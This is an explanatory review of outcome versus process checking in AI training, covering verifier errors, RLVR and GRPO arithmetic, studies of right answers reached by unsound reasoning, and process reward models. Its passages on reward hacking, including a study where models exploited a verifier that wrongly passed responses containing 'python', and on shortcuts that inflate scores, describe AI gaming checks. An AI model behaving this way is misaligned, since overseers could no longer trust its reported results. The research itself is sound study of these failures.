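# Checking results and checking steps in automated AI work: where automation follows checkability and where it does not

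## Checking a result and checking the steps behind it

People judge a piece of work by its result, by the steps that produced it, or by both. AI developers use the same kinds of checks to train their systems, to measure them, and to decide whether to accept a particular answer, proof or program. Checking the result and checking the steps can lead to different judgments of the same work.

An *outcome check* tests only the finished result, for instance by comparing it with an answer key. A *process check* tests the steps that led to the result. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors. Crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong because 13/34 is about 0.38. An outcome check passes the first calculation and fails the second, while a process check fails both.

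*Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies when this faulty method happens to work. There are 360 fractions below one that have a two-digit numerator and denominator, no zeros, and a numerator whose last digit matches the denominator's first. Crossing out the matching digits gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Checking the outcomes for a few dozen of the 360 would almost certainly expose the method, but it would pass a test made up of only those four. How much an outcome check reveals about the method therefore depends on how many cases it covers, and on which ones.

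Let a solution to a task x consist of steps z₁, z₂, …, z_T and an answer y. An outcome check evaluates y given x, so two solutions with the same answer get the same verdict, however different their steps. A process check evaluates each step z_t given x and the steps before it. In strict deduction, passing an error-free process check also guarantees a correct answer, because valid steps cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This guarantee weakens outside mathematics. For example, every step of a medical diagnosis can be reasonable and the diagnosis can still be wrong.

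Language models can also reach correct answers through wrong steps, as in the example of the crossed-out sixes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports two error rates for models trained on grade-school problems: the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the share of correctly answered problems in which human readers found at least one wrong step. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but its steps included the statements that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers chose this output because its reasoning was bad, but a check of the final answer alone would have accepted it.

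### Verifiers and their errors

The *verifier* is the program, trained model or person that does the checking. It can make a mistake by accepting bad work (a *false pass*) or by rejecting good work (a *false fail*).

People can miss even an obvious wrong step. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes in front of a probability class for engineers. No student objected for more than a minute and a half, perhaps because the answer was correct. Trained readers who are looking for mistakes do better, but they disagree with one another. For one of the models that Uesato and colleagues tested, 7.9% of right answers counted as having a bad step behind them if both readers had to see the mistake, and 31.7% did if one reader was enough.

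A checking program doesn't tire, but its rule can be too narrow or too loose. If the answer key has "1/4", a program that compares characters wrongly fails 0.25. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this brittleness in the grading of mathematics and a matching weakness in the grading of code, where a system can game an incomplete set of tests. Casting out nines is an old way of checking sums by comparing remainders after division by nine. It never rejects a correct sum, but it accepts any wrong sum that is off by a multiple of nine, such as a total copied with two digits swapped.

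How often a right answer comes from bad reasoning depends on the task. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a blind guess at a ten-digit number is almost never right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical problem solving, identifies such false passes as the main weakness of checking only final answers, but adds that its own set of problems arguably exaggerates them.

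Whether 1/4 counts as a false pass depends on the *specification*, the statement of what the work must achieve. If the specification is "give the value of 16/64", then 1/4 meets it, but if it is "show how to reduce a fraction", accepting the crossed-out sixes is an error. Many problems with checks arise because the verifier tests something narrower than what somebody wanted. Closing this gap can take a lot of work. A programmer who wants a machine to confirm that some code does its job must first state the job in a formal language, which can take as much effort as writing the code.

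### Steps and results at different levels

Whether something counts as an outcome or a process depends on the level at which someone looks at it. A proof is an outcome for the person who asked whether the theorem holds, and a sequence of steps for the person who reads it. A program is an outcome for the engineer who runs tests on it and a series of steps for the colleague who reads it line by line, while the client who ordered a whole website may see the program as one step among hundreds.

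Mixed arrangements are common for this reason. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a group that works on using machine learning to support reasoning, places systems on a scale between the two kinds of supervision. One of its in-between cases is Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of separate services, each with a clear role that an outsider can understand. Developers optimise each service only for its results within that role, so someone inspecting the whole system would see a process but would have to judge any single service by its output.

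A process check also needs steps that can be judged right or wrong on their own. Ought's example of a system without such steps is MuZero, a program that learned go, chess and shogi without human data. It has three parts, one of which looks like a model of how the game will unfold. Training adjusts all three together to raise the expected reward, so no part has to be correct about anything by itself, and a reader could not check them one by one. By contrast, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. When results come late or cannot be seen at all, checking the steps may be the only option.

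Two complications will matter for trained verifiers. First, a score attached to a step is not always a judgement of that step. Uesato and colleagues trained one model to score every line of a solution, but its training labels recorded only whether the final answer had matched the key. Second, theoretical papers sometimes define the terms differently. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats process supervision as a reward at every step and outcome supervision as the total of those rewards, revealed at the end. On that definition, a bad step lowers the score under either kind of supervision, whereas an answer key does not penalize the crossed-out sixes.

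### Training, measuring and accepting

Developers put the same check to three uses, and its errors do different damage in each.

In training, the check determines which of the system's attempts are reinforced. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the standard names outcome supervision, for feedback on the final result, and process supervision, for feedback on each step. A false pass in training reinforces faulty work, and the system may then produce more of it. In measurement, the check's results are averaged over many tasks. False passes raise that average and false fails lower it, but anyone who has estimated both error rates on a hand-checked sample can correct for them.

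The average is little help in deciding whether to accept one piece of work. Suppose a verifier accepts all good work and, by mistake, one in ten pieces of bad work. If 500 of 1,000 pieces are good, it accepts 550, of which 50 (about 9%) are bad. If only 50 of the 1,000 are good, it accepts 145, of which 95 (about 66%) are bad. How likely accepted work is to be good therefore depends on how much of the work was good before checking, which nobody yet knows for new kinds of work.

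Developers also use checks to pick the best of many attempts. This brings back some of the danger of training, because a flaw in the check that is too rare to notice in a single inspection becomes likely to let a bad attempt through when there are many. Uesato and colleagues had their models write 96 solutions to each problem before choosing one. If all 96 attempts at a hard problem are bad, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing the verifier, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

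### Why checking is often cheaper than doing, and when it is not

Solving a sudoku means searching through many possible grids, trying digits against rules that constrain one another and going back when a guess fails. Checking a filled-in grid only requires testing that one grid, by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still in place.

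A result can sometimes be checked without retracing the work that produced it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second. The security of the internet depends on that difference. An outcome check misses nothing in this case because the specification requires only the two numbers, not an account of how the solver found them.

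Problems of this sort, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The conjecture applies only to problems whose solutions are easy to check. It does not imply that checking is easier than doing in general, or indicate how much work has results that are easy to check.

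Plenty of work is no quicker to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples from across the range. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but learning whether it does people good would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking quicker. Competition problems are quick to mark with an answer key, as are programming exercises with good tests. Somebody has then done a large part of the checking work in advance, which is worthwhile only if there are many attempts to mark.

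Computing has a starker counterexample. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes, since a single line that prints a word will do. But no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Checking is hard in this comparison because the checker must handle every possible input, while the writer can choose one easy program. It gets harder still if whoever supplies the work would gain from fooling the checker, since they will look for an input on which it goes wrong.

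A checker can still reject any program that does not obviously halt, and ask for a simpler one or for an accompanying proof. In mathematics, a formal proof turns a claim about infinitely many cases into a finite text that a program can check line by line. Rejecting unclear programs raises the rate of false fails, because some of them are good. That may be worthwhile for someone delegating a job, but less so if the good solutions are all complicated.

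The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a reviewer facing a large body of code, with a second language model pointing out possible bugs. Deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it unaided, because one example is enough to prove that a bug exists. But confirming and fixing reported bugs doesn't establish that none remain, since that claim covers every input the program could receive.

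Researchers now commonly claim that AI automates work fastest when someone or something can check it. Wei calls his version of this claim "verifier's law", and Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that verifiability is the most predictive feature to look at.

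## Training on results alone

Developers can run a check millions of times if it takes little compute, so they can use it for training as well as for testing finished work. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier automatically passes or fails each one, and an update makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. The verifier usually checks only the outcome.

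Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after training it with rewards for right results rather than good steps. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a *base model*, one that has only learned to predict text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, summarize DeepSeek's observations of R1-Zero. Its answers grew longer during training, and it did very well on competition mathematics, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on some example solutions.

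Other developers took up the approach. By June 2025 Wen and colleagues were citing releases from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral as signs of a growing emphasis on learning from experience. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls RLVR the standard way to get long written reasoning from a model, and Gupta and Joshi write that it is now the basis of most open reasoning models. Published results don't always reproduce in full. DAPO, an open recipe for this kind of training, had a reported accuracy above 50%, but Wen and colleagues got about 44% when they ran it for two weeks.

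### One round of training

Most of this work uses an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). A round begins with a task that has something to check against, such as the answer 12. The model writes a group of G separate attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each attempt, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its group:

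Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

An update to the model's parameters then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. A pass counts for more when passes are rare:

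| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the group adds nothing to training because there is no difference to compare. DAPO discards such groups. The method therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

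*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full GRPO objective. The same advantage multiplies the update for every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt. Other terms limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy, but none of them depends on whether a particular step is right.

The face-mask solution reached 12 through the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". If it were one of two passing solutions in a group of eight, that statement would get +1.73, the same as the correct final answer. A failing solution in that group with nine good steps and an error in the tenth would get −0.58 on every step, including the nine good ones.

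*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit for its result. GRPO does this by averaging. A step that usually leads to wrong answers appears more often in failing attempts, so its average advantage over many groups is negative. But averaging can't remove a bad step that doesn't affect the answer. One response is to use process reward models, which score each step separately.

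### How bad work gets rewarded

A solution is *sound* if every step in it is valid. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other 70% are unsound and reach it 10% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 30 sound ones and 7 unsound ones would be rewarded, so 7 of the 37 rewarded attempts, about 19%, would be unsound even though the verifier made no mistakes about the answers. On a yes-or-no question, the unsound attempts might be right half the time. Then 35 of them would be rewarded alongside the 30 sound ones, which is more than half of the rewarded attempts.

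A verifier that also passes wrong answers makes the problem worse, especially on hard tasks, where few attempts are right. Suppose that 2% of attempts are right, and that the verifier passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones pass, so about 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

At a 2% success rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no right attempt. In a third of those, the verifier passes at least one wrong attempt, which gets a large advantage because few others in its group pass. About 29% of all groups therefore reward only wrong attempts, while just 15% contain a right one.

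Even so, training can still improve the model. In this example, a right attempt always passes and a wrong one passes one time in twenty, so wrong attempts still score lower on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures this difference with a quantity J, the share of good work that the verifier passes minus the share of bad work that it passes, which here is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In that analysis, the verifier's errors mostly just slow learning when J is positive, but the model stagnates or gets worse when J is zero or below.

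J is a good guide when errors fall at random, and some models learn well despite many random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. The performance of Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

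Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi also describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors. When the verifier wrongly passed responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When it wrongly passed responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stayed at about 64%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*.

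Real verifiers differ in whether they make more false passes or more false fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two of them on 500 mathematics answers. A rule-based checker made no false passes and 52 false fails, while a language model acting as judge made 168 false passes and 81 false fails. False fails also do harm, because they train the model away from correct solutions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a rule-based checker's false fails raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

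False passes do not always cause visible damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models against software tests that accepted some wrong programs and found no meaningful drop in performance on new tasks over 400 training steps.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models trained on outcome rewards reached right answers through unsound solutions. Mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers, written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The final answer was right on 117 problems (80.1%), but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound, about half of those with right answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, but none of the 13 had a sound solution.

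Mahdavi and colleagues had already found something similar in *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a human-graded study of problems shortlisted for the same olympiad. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes their figures. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct 14.3% of the time for OpenAI's o3-mini, 12.5% for o1 and never for DeepSeek-R1. Arguing from examples and trial and error were more common in solutions that ended in a final answer than in pure proofs, which makes sense because a number, unlike a proof, can be guessed.

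In some tests, newer models' right answers less often come with flawed reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 hard physics questions. Of 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements but not missing proofs, whereas Guo and colleagues also failed solutions for logical gaps. Some of the difference between 16% and 50% must come from this difference in grading, and some from the different subjects and models.

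Even experts find these errors hard to identify. Yeadon and colleagues collected one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between language models. In about a fifth of cases, the two sets differed on whether a solution contained an error.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for shortcuts rather than false steps. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model used guessing, searching or recall in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Across eleven models on hard science and mathematics problems, the share of right answers that involved a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which the researchers had included as a weak comparison. Shortcuts made up 2.2% of all solutions on easy problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

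Some of these shortcuts are valid mathematics. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, the match proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but the method is sufficient for someone who only wants the primes.

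The measurement is also rough. Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models as judges, and the panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They call their figures lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in their sample. For a model that rarely takes shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses, because there would be fewer shortcuts to miss and more clean solutions to flag.

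A further experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. When Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly gave up on the problems where they had been taking shortcuts instead of solving them properly.

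All these studies looked at models after training. If half of a model's right answers rest on unsound solutions, the share before training could have been lower or much higher. Ren and colleagues found fewer shortcuts in most newer versions of the GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus models (Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception), but successive versions differ in more than their reinforcement learning.

### Whether training also improves the reasoning

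Wen and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison in response to a puzzle about *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models on a single attempt, but Yue and colleagues had found that the base models often overtake the trained ones when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for arithmetic, that training changes what a model outputs but not how it represents errors internally.

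Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K counts lucky guesses as successes. A solver that picked at random from 1,000 possible answers would have a 64% chance of picking the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO recipe. On two recent sets of American competition problems, the base model caught up on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts.

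The effect was weaker elsewhere. On two easier benchmarks, the base model already found good solutions within a few tries, and on a third, which contained many physics problems, training did not improve results. A language model judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. With 1,024 attempts to choose from, even a rare false pass can decide the result. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution, and the gap remained when they required every run to approve.

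During their own training run, they also tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. It rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

Their mathematical argument explains how an outcome check can favour sound reasoning without testing it. Let p be the share of attempts that are sound, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are:

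- sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

Whenever α is larger than β, sound attempts gain on average and unsound ones lose. In the earlier example, p was 0.3, α was 1 and β was 0.1, so σ is about 0.48. Sound attempts then average +1.30 and unsound attempts −0.56. But only nine in ten unsound attempts fail, and these get −0.77 each. The one in ten that pass get +1.30, the same as any sound attempt.

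So training can reinforce many unsound solutions even as sound ones become more common. If the share of attempts that were sound in the example rose from 30% to 60%, the share of rewarded attempts that were unsound would fall from 19% to about 6%. Guo and colleagues measured how much unsound reasoning remained after training, and Wen and colleagues measured whether training had reduced it, so their findings are compatible.

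The argument depends on α being larger than β, and Wen and colleagues accept that this may not always hold. On a hard problem, a full derivation might reach the right answer only 40% of the time because of slips, while a well-informed guess is right 60% of the time. Training would then favour the guess. Training can also reinforce a particular shortcut even when it discourages unsound attempts on average. In the example, the average pass rate is 37%, so any shortcut that works more often than that has a positive average advantage.

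The argument also assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a small model. They cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether the model's answer changed, and checked whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. After RLVR, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 tasks and was less sufficient by itself on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the others, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well, and rewarding the answer puts little pressure on reasoning that the model doesn't need.

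*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a clearer decline on tasks that combine images and text. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the share of solutions whose reasoning did not match their answer rose from 6% to 19% in the later stages.

On some hard problems, rewarding right answers does not produce more of them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Between 17% and 30% of these, depending on the model, were still below 10% at the end of training, even though the model had sometimes answered them correctly during training. The reasoning behind those right answers was often incoherent or wrong. Chen, He and Zhao then fixed the ratio at one passing attempt to seven failures for every problem, but the gap between the learned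 and unlearned problems remained.

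## Training on steps scored by people or models

With process supervision, training can reinforce the good steps in a solution and discourage the bad ones. Individual steps have no answer key, so developers usually train a second model to score them. This *process reward model* (PRM) estimates how likely each step is to be correct, while an *outcome reward model* (ORM) estimates how likely the whole solution is to have the right result.

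*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to process reward models (PRMs) because they are learned judges. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) introduced an automatic check of the result to replace an opaque learned judge that a model could game, and a PRM brings that kind of judge back at every step. How much this matters depends partly on where the PRM's training labels come from.

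### Where the scores come from

Uesato and colleagues gave human annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

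Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected a far larger dataset, PRM800K, for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (technically valid but misleading). To avoid spending labellers' time on obvious errors, the researchers looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM), which must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random. Selecting solutions this way also skewed the data towards mistakes that lead to a wrong answer. Labellers would seldom have seen a solution like the crossed-out sixes, which reaches the right result by a wrong method.

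Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several later methods that derive step labels from final answers instead. The best known is Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023). It takes a solution up to and including the step being scored, has a model write several continuations, and compares their final answers with the answer key. The step's score is the fraction of continuations whose answers match.

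Suppose a solution contains the false step 3 × 4 = 14. If 3 of 8 continuations correct the error and reach the right answer, the step scores 0.375. A valid step that begins a difficult argument may score 0 because the model can't complete it. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but would score 1, since every continuation starts from the correct answer, 1/4. The score measures how useful a step is to one model, and a model that is better at correcting mistakes gives false steps higher scores.

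*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to a cruder version of the label, which passes a step if any continuation succeeds. Sampling more continuations makes this label a less accurate test of whether a step is valid. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a false step, the label passes that step 57% of the time with eight continuations and 81% with sixteen.

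PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, gets step scores from outcome labels without writing any continuations. As *BioPRM* (2026) notes in passing, this kind of derivation works only for reward models of a particular mathematical form. The developer trains a language model π so that the quantity

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest. Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and y stands for the whole written solution. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

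r(y) = Σₜ β log [π(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁) / π_ref(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁)]

Each term then serves as its step's score. A step to which π assigns three times the reference model's probability scores about +1.10β, and one to which it assigns half that model's probability scores about −0.69β. PRIME keeps retraining this scorer on new outcome labels while the main model learns. The weakness is that training compares only the sum of the scores with a label, so it lowers the total for a wrong solution without ensuring that the step containing the error gets the low score.

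To choose between whole solutions, a developer also has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, and twenty to 0.36, so long solutions score lower even when no step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step score avoids this but can reverse the ranking. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70 has a product of 0.67, so it ranks above the ten-step solution by product, but it ranks below it by lowest score, 0.70 against 0.95.

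The rule for combining step scores also has to suit the labels. In Uesato and colleagues' data, each label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct, so the last score already covers the whole solution. Multiplying these scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process supervision with outcome supervision on grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate complete human solutions, which they count as process supervision because the training text supplies every step. The other started from five worked examples and then trained only on its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the most common answer was taken as its final answer.

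The final answer was wrong on 22.3% of problems with process supervision and on 23.5% with outcome supervision. The gap in reasoning was larger. Among problems with right answers, 11.4% of the process-supervised model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-supervised model's. Both reasoning figures are averages over readers who often disagreed, but the outcome-supervised model did worse whether one reader's objection was enough or both had to object. However, it needed much less human-written text for training, with answers of one to four tokens per question, while the human solutions ran to hundreds.

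In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that an ORM can behave like a PRM. Their ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its line-by-line scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used the ORM to choose among the imitation model's solutions, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% with a PRM. For the outcome-supervised model, replacing the answer key with the ORM's scores as the training reward cut that share from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

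Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. They had the solver write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let different methods pick one, without training the solver on the scores. The PRM's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time and the ORM's 72.4%, while the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. They also tested 234 recent questions from school examinations in calculus, chemistry and physics and from mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each. There the PRM's pick was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

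The two reward models had learned from different data, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. One kind of small model was trained on the large PRM's label for each step, another on its label for the whole solution, and a third on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Step labels did best at every size of dataset. But the large PRM's whole-solution labels also beat the answer key, probably because the PRM rejected solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. So some of the advantage of step labels over an answer key comes from better judgement of the whole solution and would remain if nobody located the errors. All these figures measure how many of the chosen solutions had the right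 final answer, not how many were sound.

### How well step checkers find errors

ProcessBench, a test by Zheng and colleagues, directly measures how well a checker finds errors in solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the checker must name the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on error-free ones. A checker that approves everything scores 0 because a = 0.

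Fan and colleagues collected results for checkers trained in different ways. In the results below, GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems and Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems. The average also includes two sets of intermediate difficulty.

| Checker | Source of its step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
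| EurusPRM, stage 1 (from PRIME) | Outcomes | 54.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The Math-Shepherd and PRM800K rows share a base model, so they are the best evidence here on the effect of labels. The two checkers score similarly on easy problems but far apart on hard ones. That is roughly what one would expect if valid steps on hard problems often don't help a model reach the answer, although the two training sets also differed in other ways.

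General language models that read and criticise a solution compete strongly with process reward models (PRMs). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites ProcessBench's early finding that PRMs did worse than such critics and performed poorly on problems harder than those in the standard GSM8K and MATH sets. In the newer results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training as a checker, slightly above the best of the older PRMs in the table.

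The TIPS row shows results for Fan and colleagues' own method. The checker reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is right. Its reward is 1 if that last prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces everything in a successful response, including the reasoning and the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised the checker's score from 60.3 to 85.2.

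Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory. Let Z be the checker's written thoughts, Y the true labels of the steps, D the true outcome, and R what the checker has taken in from its first reading of the solution. If Pₑ is the rate at which it gets the outcome wrong, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thoughts contain about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before any thinking, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows which steps are correct. If the two outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the checker is wrong 10% of the time after thinking (0.47 bits), and knowing which steps are correct fully determines the outcome (0 bits), then the thoughts must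 contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

The bound is weaker than it may sound, because a checker could satisfy it without locating a single error. When the steps determine the outcome, knowing that a solution fails already tells you that at least one step is bad. Finding the first bad step among ten can take more than three bits of information, but the bound never exceeds one bit.

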